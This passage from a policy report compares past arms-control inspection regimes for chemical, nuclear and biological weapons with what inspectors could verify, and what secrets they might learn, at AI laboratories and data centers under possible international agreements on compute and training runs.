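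No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, so UNIDIR's description of them as rare overstates their use under this convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, still prepares for one, and its member states have repeatedly asked it to stay ready, according to OPCW (2025).

There are several plausible explanations for why the right to demand an inspection has gone unused. An accuser has to give the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The Joint Chiefs had seen the same risk in seabed inspections. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect appears innocent. The accused state might also respond with a challenge of its own. Perhaps the threat of inspection has deterred some cheating too, but there is little evidence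 of this because the right has not been used.

The OPCW's thousands of routine inspections are good evidence that chemical companies can tolerate inspectors who know what they have come to check. But there is almost no evidence about whether managed access can resolve a serious accusation against a hostile government at a secret site.

Routine methods can miss chemical weapons, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a weapons program. By 2016, OPCW inspectors were thought to have seen that program eliminated, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In August 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, Syria's former chemical weapons experts told the OPCW about another site, which inspectors visited in early 2026, once it was safe enough (OPCW, 2026). A search of other sites that May found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial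 bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

The hidden munitions in Syria show that a right to enter any site is of limited use until someone knows which site to name. The inspectors learned where to look from people who had worked in the program. The case isn't evidence that managed access fails, because nobody had requested a challenge inspection.

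### Centrifuge halls

In a uranium enrichment plant, the main secret and the equipment inspectors most need to check are in the same hall. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and nuclear weapons usually need about 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how operators connect them and how long the uranium stays in the system.

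Centrifuge designs are kept secret both to protect companies' commercial interests and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program. An inspector who learned enough about the machines could also help a country build nuclear weapons, which inspections are meant to prevent.

The IAEA can do much of its work outside the hall, by weighing the cylinders of uranium that go in and come out and measuring their enrichment. If $F$ is the weight of uranium fed in, $P$ the product and $W$ the waste, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235, then

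$$F=P+W, \qquad Fx_F=Px_P+Wx_W$$

A plant that enriches natural uranium to 4 percent uranium-235 and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste should use about 9 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product. If the cylinders contain noticeably less uranium-235 than they should, some may have gone elsewhere. But the accounts for the declared uranium would still balance if an operator brought in undeclared uranium and removed everything made from it, so inspectors also have to look inside the hall.

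Between 1980 and 1983, six countries with an interest in centrifuges worked with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, to agree how inspectors could enter centrifuge plants that held secrets. They settled on *limited-frequency unannounced access*. Inspectors may ask to enter the cascade hall without warning, perhaps four to twelve times a year at a mid-sized plant, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. The centrifuges stay closed while inspectors follow an agreed route and compare the visible pipework with what they saw earlier. They can also measure radiation from the pipes to check the enrichment of the gas inside.

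The two hours give the operator time to cover sensitive equipment, but should not be enough to remove extra pipes and restore a cascade to its declared layout. Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths, because tiny particles of uranium can show the highest enrichment a plant has reached. The operator cannot easily clean up the particles, but laboratory results take weeks.

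A case in Iran suggests that unannounced inspections can catch important changes. In January 2023 inspectors arrived at the Fordow plant without notice and found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. Later samples contained uranium particles enriched to almost 84 percent, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. The inspectors had noticed the change from the pipework, without having to learn how the centrifuges worked.

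Unannounced access works only at plants the inspectors know about. Fordow became public in 2009 after Western intelligence agencies found it. The IAEA looks for undeclared activities under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary inspection arrangements. It lets inspectors visit more kinds of places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already at the site.

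The Additional Protocol also provides for managed access. A host can ask for it to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others make nuclear weapons, or for reasons of safety or physical security. The arrangements must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity there. Under the protocol, the inspectors' task therefore takes priority over the host's secrets, but a host and the IAEA may disagree about what that task requires.

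The United States used managed access but also kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. It could do so because, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, it could choose how much of the Additional Protocol to accept. It was evidently willing to protect commercial secrets by covering equipment and controlling the inspectors' route, but did not trust these measures to protect its most sensitive military sites.

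### Warheads and information barriers

At the SS-25 bases, inspectors only had to distinguish one warhead from three. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to confirm that the object in a sealed container was a real weapon. They could do this by measuring its gamma rays and neutrons, but a detailed measurement could also reveal how much plutonium it contains, its exact composition and some of its design. No nuclear-armed state wants a rival to have this information, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty forbids helping non-nuclear states acquire nuclear weapons.

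An information barrier shows an inspector the result of a measurement without revealing the underlying data. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. Their designs checked whether a container held plutonium, whether its mix of plutonium isotopes was suitable for weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. A computer inside a shielded box analyzed the radiation and turned on a green or red light for each check.

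The host needs to know that the box will not store the measurement or leak it through a radio signal, a power cable or a pattern in the lights, while the inspector needs to know that the host cannot make the green light come on at will. Each has equal reason to distrust a box that the other has built. The host may also refuse to let the inspector take the box away for examination after it has measured a real warhead.

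Designing the equipment jointly helps, and so does choosing it at random. The host can supply several identical boxes, and the inspector picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged some of the boxes, the inspector may take home a rigged one, and if it has rigged them all, it escapes detection only if the inspector's laboratory misses the tampering. Simple hardware makes the examination easier. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a detector based on the 6502, a 1970s processor that is small enough to check thoroughly and that nobody would have designed with warhead inspections in mind.

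Even a perfect box checks only the properties its designers chose, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass all three trilateral tests without being a warhead. Comparing the object with a known warhead gives a stronger result, but the inspector must then establish that the reference warhead is genuine, perhaps by choosing it at random from missiles on active duty.

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014 to make this comparison without ever recording the secret. Neutrons pass through the object and reach an array of detectors behind it. Suppose the reference warhead would add $n_i$ counts to detector $i$. The host, which knows this number, loads the detector beforehand with $N-n_i$ counts and does not reveal how many. When the inspector tests an object that adds $m_i$ counts, the total is

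$$N-n_i+m_i$$

If the object matches the reference, every detector shows about $N$, a number the inspector already knows. A different object produces a visible pattern, so a host reveals information only when it tries to cheat or makes a mistake.

The host might cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors that should be identical, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the inspected object. If the host has prepared one set for a real warhead and the other for a fake, there is a 50 percent chance that the inspector will use them the wrong way round and expose the fraud. After five rounds, the chance of catching it is about 97 percent. The host and the inspector no longer have to trust a computer with the secret, but they still need working detectors and a genuine reference warhead.

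States have tested several of these devices, but no treaty has used an information barrier to count warheads. The Trilateral Initiative ended without any routine inspections. Technical problems remained, but neither the United States nor Russia was obliged to submit warheads to inspection, so it is hard to say whether better devices would have changed the outcome.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

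The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union exploited this by running a huge secret weapons program after joining. From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants. It would also have allowed visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations, with managed access to protect the hosts' secrets.

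Biology lacks most of the features that helped inspectors elsewhere. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. A small sample can become a large stock within days, and workers may be able to sterilize the equipment before inspectors arrive. The convention also allows states to keep dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, so finding anthrax in a laboratory does not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to judge whether the type and amount fitted the stated purpose. Vaynman and Volpe describe this problem as low distinguishability, and complete access would only partly solve it.

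Sampling is also riskier for the host. A trace of chemical residue may give a competitor some clues about a process, but a swab from a fermenter can pick up living cells of a strain the company has spent years improving, and a competitor could grow more of them. For some products, the strain is the plant's most valuable secret. American drug companies opposed routine visits, whereas American chemical manufacturers had helped design their industry's inspection rules and supported the chemical convention.

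In 1994 Russian experts visited facilities owned by the American company Pfizer under a separate arrangement among Russia, Britain and the United States, and the experience reportedly hardened the drug companies' views. The visits were meant to build confidence after the Soviet program was exposed, but Pfizer had little to gain from showing its operations to experts from a country that had just been caught cheating.

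Britain and several other governments had more encouraging results from practice visits to vaccine plants and similar sites. They generally reported that hosts could protect commercial information by agreeing on a route, covering labels and restricting sampling. These visits are fair evidence that a company can keep its secrets during an inspection, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could find a weapons program that a government was trying to hide, because most of the hosts were cooperative.

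On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with further changes. He argued that it would do little to verify compliance or deter cheating, and would endanger national security and confidential business information. Other governments declined to go ahead without the United States, and the talks collapsed.

Trade secrets were therefore one stated reason, but there is good evidence that biodefense, research on protecting people against germ weapons, mattered at least as much. Coe and Vaynman quote the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that the United States gave up the chance of routine and challenge inspections in the 1990s "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ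 bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists could do it. American officials considered these projects defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. Inspectors could also have learned which threats the United States did not know how to counter.

Several governments besides the American one disliked the draft. Iran, China and others wanted it to loosen export controls on biological technology, which Western states refused. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that its critics thought would create loopholes. The new Bush administration was also skeptical of multilateral treaties in general and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change the same year.

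The episode is therefore a less clear warning about trade secrets than *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests. Industry's objections made the protocol harder to defend in Washington, but the practice visits suggest that managed access could have met many of those objections. It could have done much less about the difficulty of recognizing the technology's military use, or about the government's wish to keep its own biodefense work secret.

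### What each arrangement protected and gave up

| Place | What the host protected | How | What certainty the inspectors gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Missile factories** | Permitted missiles and the inside of the plant | Inspectors at the gate, size limits, an X-ray of one stage | Whether the state was building or hiding missiles elsewhere |
| **SS-25 bases** | Missile and warhead design | Neutron readings from outside, one canister opened at random | Direct sight of most of the missiles |
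| **Chemical plants under challenge** | Unrelated products, papers and military equipment | Negotiated access, covers, random selection, limited sample analysis | What the host removed before the team arrived, and some of what it covered |
| **Centrifuge halls** | The design of the machines | A delay of up to two hours, an agreed route, closed machines | What happened between visits, and at undeclared plants |
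| **Other nuclear sites** | Commercial secrets and weapons-related information | Managed access, and in the American case complete exclusion of some sites | What covered or excluded areas contained |
| **Warheads (trials only)** | Composition and design | Yes-or-no lights, or detectors loaded in advance | Any detail beyond the agreed test, which also depends on an honest device or a genuine reference warhead |
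| **Biological plants (never adopted)** | Strains, processes and biodefense work | Managed visits and limits on sampling in the draft | All the assurance that inspections might have given, because the protocol failed |

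## What could an inspector learn inside an AI laboratory or data center?

The inspectors at Votkinsk could measure part of a missile without learning how to build one. At an AI site, the harm from inspection would depend on what inspectors saw that the host's rivals didn't already know. Those rivals already know a lot about some parts of the site.

### Buildings and power

Large data centers are hard to hide. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a big site needs rows of fans or cooling towers, usually outdoors, as well as backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a research institute finds these features in commercial satellite pictures and uses them to estimate how much power the computers can draw:

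$$\text{power for computers}=\frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit}\times\text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, measured their fans and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Most estimates are rougher, though about four in five should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A mistake about the type of cooling once led to an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin.

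In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and misses many smaller ones, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden. But some buildings are hard to assess from outside, such as those built to Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external cooling fans and can still hold tens of thousands of chips. Governments have better satellites and other sources, so they presumably know more.

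A visitor could learn the site's exact capacity and, more importantly, its layout, such as which transformers feed which halls and whether the site could keep running if one failed. This information would be of little use to a rival firm but very useful to someone planning an attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to impose costs on a rival. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that starting up a 100-megawatt American data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life. That figure is for delays, not sabotage, but it gives a rough idea of what lost time is worth.

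### Chips and the network

Epoch AI uses its power estimates to work out how many chips a site could hold. It usually has to guess the type of chip from what the owner had bought about three months before the site opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha* give such estimates for a Chinese and an American site, expressing capacity as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

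| Site | Power for computers | Capacity in H100s | Cost | H100s per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Huawei, Horinger** | 170 MW | 81,000 | $6.4 billion | about 480 |
| **Google, Omaha** | 237 MW | 199,000 | $9.0 billion | about 840 |

The last column depends heavily on which chips the owner has installed. If Huawei's chips were as efficient as Google's, Horinger would have the capacity of about 143,000 H100s instead of 81,000. An inspector could identify the chips by reading the labels on a few racks. That information would mainly benefit a rival government. American officials, for example, would learn how well their restrictions on chip exports to China were working.

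Competitors would be more interested in the network. During a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and a poor network leaves many of them idle. Satellite images don't show the cables, but an engineer who walked through a hall could learn a lot from the switches and how many racks each one connects. A map of the network would also help someone plan a later break-in.

Thieves have already targeted this kind of knowledge. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine.

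### Records of use and failure

Operators record how busy their chips are and when the chips fail, but outsiders see very little of this. Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* cites colored smears, left by moving fans in a satellite picture, as part of the evidence that a building at Horinger is operating. The smears don't show what the building's computers are doing.

AI companies sometimes publish how often their computers fail. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A rival state with regular access to such records would learn how reliable the host's computers were and how fast the host could mobilize them in a crisis. Daley points out that even summary data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. He says the host must also consider what future AI systems could infer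 from data that inspectors store today. The length of a missile, by contrast, will reveal little more in ten years than it does now.

A rival firm could learn from the records about experiments that a company leaves out of its publications. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model and noted that this excluded earlier research and tests. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares this figure with an outside estimate of about $1.6 billion for the company's servers. The servers do many jobs over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the published figure covered only a small part of the work. A competitor who saw the full records could avoid repeating DeepSeek's failed experiments.

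### Workloads, customers and government work

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not show who uses it. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, and AI companies often keep their deals to rent computers secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

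An inspector with access to job lists or chip memory could learn a lot about users, including who they are. Chips that run a chatbot hold whatever its users type, which might include a hospital's patient notes or a manufacturer's unreleased designs. Some users may be in countries that never joined the agreement, and showing their data to inspectors could break privacy laws.

Governments keep much of their most sensitive work on separate systems, which limits how much of it shares a cluster with commercial jobs. But an inspector might do harm without seeing that work, because an attacker who learned from the inspection which sites support national security would know where to strike first.

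Laboratories also have to protect what they discover with their models. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings, and have not published their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers do not share the flaws. But moving to those standards takes time, and both companies expect to be changing their own systems into the first half of 2027. Until others have switched too, a foreign intelligence service that learned the details might be able to read messages their senders believed were safe.

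An inspector checking the size of a training run would have no reason to see these findings. But the company being inspected also holds them, and a detailed record of its computing jobs might help a rival work out the timing that the companies are withholding.

### Training data, code and ideas

Outsiders know that large language models are trained mostly on text from the web, books and computer code. Companies keep the details secret, including the proportions, the methods for filtering out poor text, and the exercises they pay experts to write. A list of file names would reveal some of this to a competitor, and copyright holders who are suing the company might want the list even more.

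The training code contains many small improvements that the company has never published. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques and know-how "algorithmic insights". They cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold improvement each year. On that trend, a competitor who learned a full year of unpublished improvements could get the result of a $300 million training run for about $100 million, though few thefts would be that complete.

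A valuable idea can be short enough to pass on in conversation. Most language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Experts at a workshop held for the same study said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A visitor to a laboratory might learn one from a diagram on a whiteboard, without copying any files. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, without reaching the systems where the company builds its models.

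A stolen idea does limited damage because the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, and some ideas are valuable for only a few weeks before others discover them. The danger therefore comes mainly from countries with large AI industries, which are also the countries most likely to send inspectors.

### Model weights

A thief can copy a model's weights whole. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its owner stores each one in a single byte, or eight bits. The file is then about a terabyte, and over a connection of one gigabit per second the copying takes

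$$\frac{10^{12}\times 8\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}}=8{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 2.2\ \text{hours}$$

Storing each weight in two bytes would double the time, and a connection ten times faster would cut it to about 13 minutes. The weights would also fit on a portable drive. The training data are bulkier. Fifteen trillion word fragments, at about four bytes each, would take five and a half days to send over the slower connection.

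The clearest difference from a missile is that stolen weights are already a working product. A spy who stole the complete drawings of a Pershing II would still have needed a factory, special materials and years of testing. To run the stolen model, a thief would need at least 13 H100s to hold the weights in memory, a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish this immediate use from the value of a stolen idea, which can improve every later model the thief builds and may be worth more in the long run.

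However, the risk to the weights depends much more on the type of access inspectors have than on whether they visit. An inspector who only walks through the hall cannot take the weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers by looking at a rack. The risk becomes serious if inspectors connect equipment, run their own software or leave a device behind.

Outsiders can also get part of a model's value without entering the building. In *distillation*, they send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, warned that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier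 AI Capabilities*, adds that distillation aims to capture how a model reasons. The new model is an imitation, not a copy of the weights, but companies are already losing some of what they would want to protect from inspectors.

### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers, including DeepSeek, let anyone download the weights of their models. Inspectors cannot steal weights that are already public, and foreign governments can test these models without inspecting a laboratory. If every leading developer did the same, a host would have much less to fear from inspection.

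A developer that publishes its model's weights still keeps many secrets. Researchers can work out some of its methods from the weights, but not all, and they cannot recover most of the training data. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang, DeepSeek's founder, discusses the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models. There would have been little to leak if the published weights had already revealed these things. The weights themselves are also secret until release, and a company can publish one model while withholding a stronger one.

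### Staff

Anyone can look up researchers' papers and career histories online, but a visitor could also learn who is working on which project, whose opinion counts, and perhaps who is unhappy or short of money. Intelligence services want this information because it helps them recruit informants. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of actual cases, but AI companies seem to share the concern. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

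Staff interviews are also among the more useful inspection tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that they would work for a wide range of claims, since employees usually know what a training run was for. But hosts cannot conceal the sensitive part of a conversation as they would cover a machine, so a researcher who explains why a run was permitted may have to describe what was new about it.

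### What the secrets are worth and how well companies protect them

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Investors would presumably pay much less for the company if its competitors could all run its models, though the figure also reflects its staff, customers and access to chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of American GDP. Someone who steals a model's weights gets part of the benefit of this spending for almost nothing.

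The usual scale for how well a company protects its weights comes from a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company that helped write the study, mentions 38 ways of attacking a developer and five levels of security. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 4 Financial Times report that placed both companies at or just below level 3. Security at that level is enough to keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled government hackers. The rating came from two unnamed people, so it is probably best treated as approximate.

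RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings at security level 5 for models that matter to national security, though RAND's researchers do not recommend one level for every company. Protecting ideas at the two highest levels could require isolated rooms that block stray electronic signals, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel.

Admitting inspectors may add little danger if foreign hackers can already steal the weights. This argument for inspection is reasonable but limited, because hackers may get caught and cannot ask an engineer to explain what they have found. It also gets weaker as security improves. A company at level 5 would keep most of its own employees away from its secrets, so foreign inspectors could become one of the easiest ways in. Laboratories may therefore become less willing to accept inspectors as they get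 better at stopping spies.

### Between missiles and biotechnology

Vaynman and Volpe did not score AI in their dataset, but they predict from their theory that it will fall into the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings. They also expect AI to spread so widely through armed forces and economies that even a limited look at its algorithms could reveal something about other weapons or products.

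The second part of this forecast is convincing, given how many different secrets can share a single data center. How hard it is to distinguish military AI from civilian AI depends more on what an agreement limits. If states banned military AI, inspectors would have to make that distinction even though the same model can summarize a contract or an intelligence report, and switching between them takes only a new instruction. If an agreement limited the size of training runs instead, inspectors would only have to tell a large training run from other computing, which is still difficult but probably easier.

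Daley places the computing behind frontier AI somewhere between missiles in silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is easier to monitor than a fermenter because it is a physical installation that needs a lot of power and depends on a few chip suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also concludes that satellite images could help monitor future AI agreements, although it relies partly on Epoch AI's work and so is not independent evidence. This applies to the building and its chips, but the workload inside is much more like the contents of a fermenter, because an outsider cannot tell what it is for.

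Clusters may also become harder to see if developers learn to spread a training run across many smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use them instead of what states build. A ban on certain cyberattacks, for example, would not require anyone to enter a data center. They acknowledge the drawback that other states can respond only after the damage is done. With AI, someone might also have copied the model's weights by then.

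## How much access would an agreement on AI need?

Outsiders can confirm that a data center is off much more easily than they can find out what its computers are doing. The access inspectors need therefore depends mainly on the rule they are checking. The table compares six rules that states might adopt.

| Rule | What outsiders must establish | How far satellites, power and supply records go | What else they need |
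| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shutdown of large clusters** | The chips are off and stay off | Most of the way, at known sites | Occasional entry, seals or cameras |
| **Register of chips** | How many chips there are, and where | Useful for totals, poor for single sites | Entry to count a sample |
| **Advance declaration of large training runs** | No large run starts without notice | They show which sites could do one | Workload records, and entry if something looks wrong |
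| **Cap on training computation** | No run exceeds the limit, even if split between sites | A rough ceiling on the total | Checked accounts of nearly all chip time |
| **Limit on capability** | No model is more capable than agreed | Almost nowhere | Tests of the models, and evidence that there are no others |
| **Ban on a military use** | What armed forces do with a model | Almost nowhere, until the use becomes visible | Access to military systems and their records |

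Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it, and would carry it out only under monitoring. Neither country would have to slow down. Each would get warning of the other's biggest projects, which could spare it an expensive emergency effort to catch up. Daley thinks both would want this only if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected to turn its lead into a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

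### Shutting down clusters

Infrared images, power readings and stopped fans would soon show whether a known site had shut down. The evidence would be much weaker if an agreement allowed part of the site to keep running. At a 170-megawatt site like Huawei's at Horinger, an outsider would struggle to tell 10 megawatts of forbidden computing from permitted work.

Hidden data centers are harder to monitor from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to evade detection, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data center inside a power plant. It suggests combining satellites with customs data, financial records and whistleblowers, because even if a state hides the heat, its purchases may be traceable or an unhappy employee may report the site.

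Inspectors would probably want to enter known sites too, mainly to confirm that nobody had moved the chips elsewhere. They could seal the racks or leave cameras behind. Chips that are switched off are not processing anyone's data, so the visit would expose little beyond the hardware and layout. A shutdown would require the host to reveal much less than under Daley's agreement, but to give up much more. The INF Treaty involved a similar exchange, since it replaced a limit on missiles with a ban, which was easier to check.

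### Counting chips

A register requires outsiders to know how many AI chips a country has and where they are, but not what the chips are doing. Few companies make advanced chips, so sales and customs records cover much of the supply. As with uranium, the chips a country has made or imported should equal those it has registered, exported or scrapped. This check is unreliable if a country makes its own chips or has old ones that nobody recorded. China makes its own, so an agreement like Daley's might also need inspectors at chip factories, which Wasil and colleagues include among their methods.

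Satellites cannot replace the register, since even Epoch AI's database misses many smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips might report their own location by timing signals to servers around the world. This would reveal only each chip's rough location, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports.

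Inspectors would not have to check every rack. Suppose that the host has misreported 1 percent of its declared racks, and that inspectors choose 300 at random from the full list. The probability that they find at least one misreported rack is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.95$$

The same 300 checks work about equally well for 10,000 racks or a million. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of catching a smaller violation, such as a misreporting rate of 0.1 percent. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize every misreported rack they check, and that the host cannot correct a rack after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen. If inspectors recognized only four in five, their chance of catching a violation would fall to about 91 percent.

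One percent can still be a lot of computing. If 10,000 racks hold 72 chips each, 1 percent of them is 7,200 chips.

Sampling also cannot detect undeclared sites, because inspectors choose racks from a declared list. They could check every declared rack in the country, find no errors, and still not know about racks in a secret building. A careful cheater would have good reason to keep its declared sites in order. As with Syria's hidden munitions, states would need supply records, intelligence or informants to find secret clusters.

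### Declaring large training runs

Suppose that Daley's agreement set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The American government used this figure for a reporting rule in 2023. An H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in theory and might manage 40 percent of that in training. The run would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4\times 10^{15}\times 86{,}400}\approx 2.9\ \text{million chip-days}$$

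Google's site in Omaha, with the capacity of about 199,000 H100s, could finish it in roughly two weeks, and Horinger would take about five weeks. The 7,200 misreported chips would need 13 months if they were no faster than H100s.

Satellites could show both governments that Omaha and Horinger are big enough for such a run, but not that one had begun. An agreement would therefore need evidence about the workload from the start, and inspectors could not get it just by entering the building. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors probably could not detect an unauthorized run without chips that log their own activity.

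In Daley's design, national law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A technical body run jointly by the two countries would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. It would ask for managed access only when something suggested a violation. Most access would be a regular flow of data, and visits would be rare.

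But the visits would have to be quick. Under the chemical weapons timetable, inspectors can wait about five days to enter an undeclared site, which is a third of the time Omaha would need for the whole training run. Daley points out that if the technical body detects a run only after someone has trained the model and copied it, the other side gets information but no warning. He wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

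A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> might also miss the most important runs. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less computation than this to train, often much less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A lower threshold would cover these models, but also more companies and smaller sites.

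A state has less reason to cheat on a requirement to declare its runs than on a cap, because it can carry out any run it likes as long as it gives notice, and hiding one would gain it only surprise.

### Capping training computation

A cap requires much more accurate measurement than a declaration threshold. A company that is unsure whether a run will exceed the threshold can declare it anyway, but going even slightly over a cap is a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a record of what its chips have done, outsiders check it, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run.

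The accounts have to be nearly complete. Four percent of Omaha's capacity is about 8,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. If a developer could combine leftover time at ten such sites, 0.4 percent at each would be enough. Power readings are too imprecise for this, since Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to reveal only large violations.

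Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared computing was what the operator said it was, and checking that no undeclared computing took place at known or hidden data centers. Their main methods are security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images only as a supplement. They think the methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

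A fixed cap also restricts developers less each year. If training methods keep improving about threefold a year, in two years a developer will need only a ninth of the computation for the same result. The parties could lower the cap to match, but inspectors would then have to look for a run that 900 H100s could finish in a year, at a site using one or two megawatts. Keeping the same limit on capability would therefore require more and more access. Even a falling cap would miss some progress, because models can become more capable without a new training run by doing more computation when they answer a question.

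### Limiting capability, and the perplexity proposal

States could avoid the problem of improving methods by limiting what models can do instead of how much computation goes into them. OpenAI suggested a way to measure this in November 2026. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Testers can then give it text it has not seen and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Its average *loss* and its *perplexity* are

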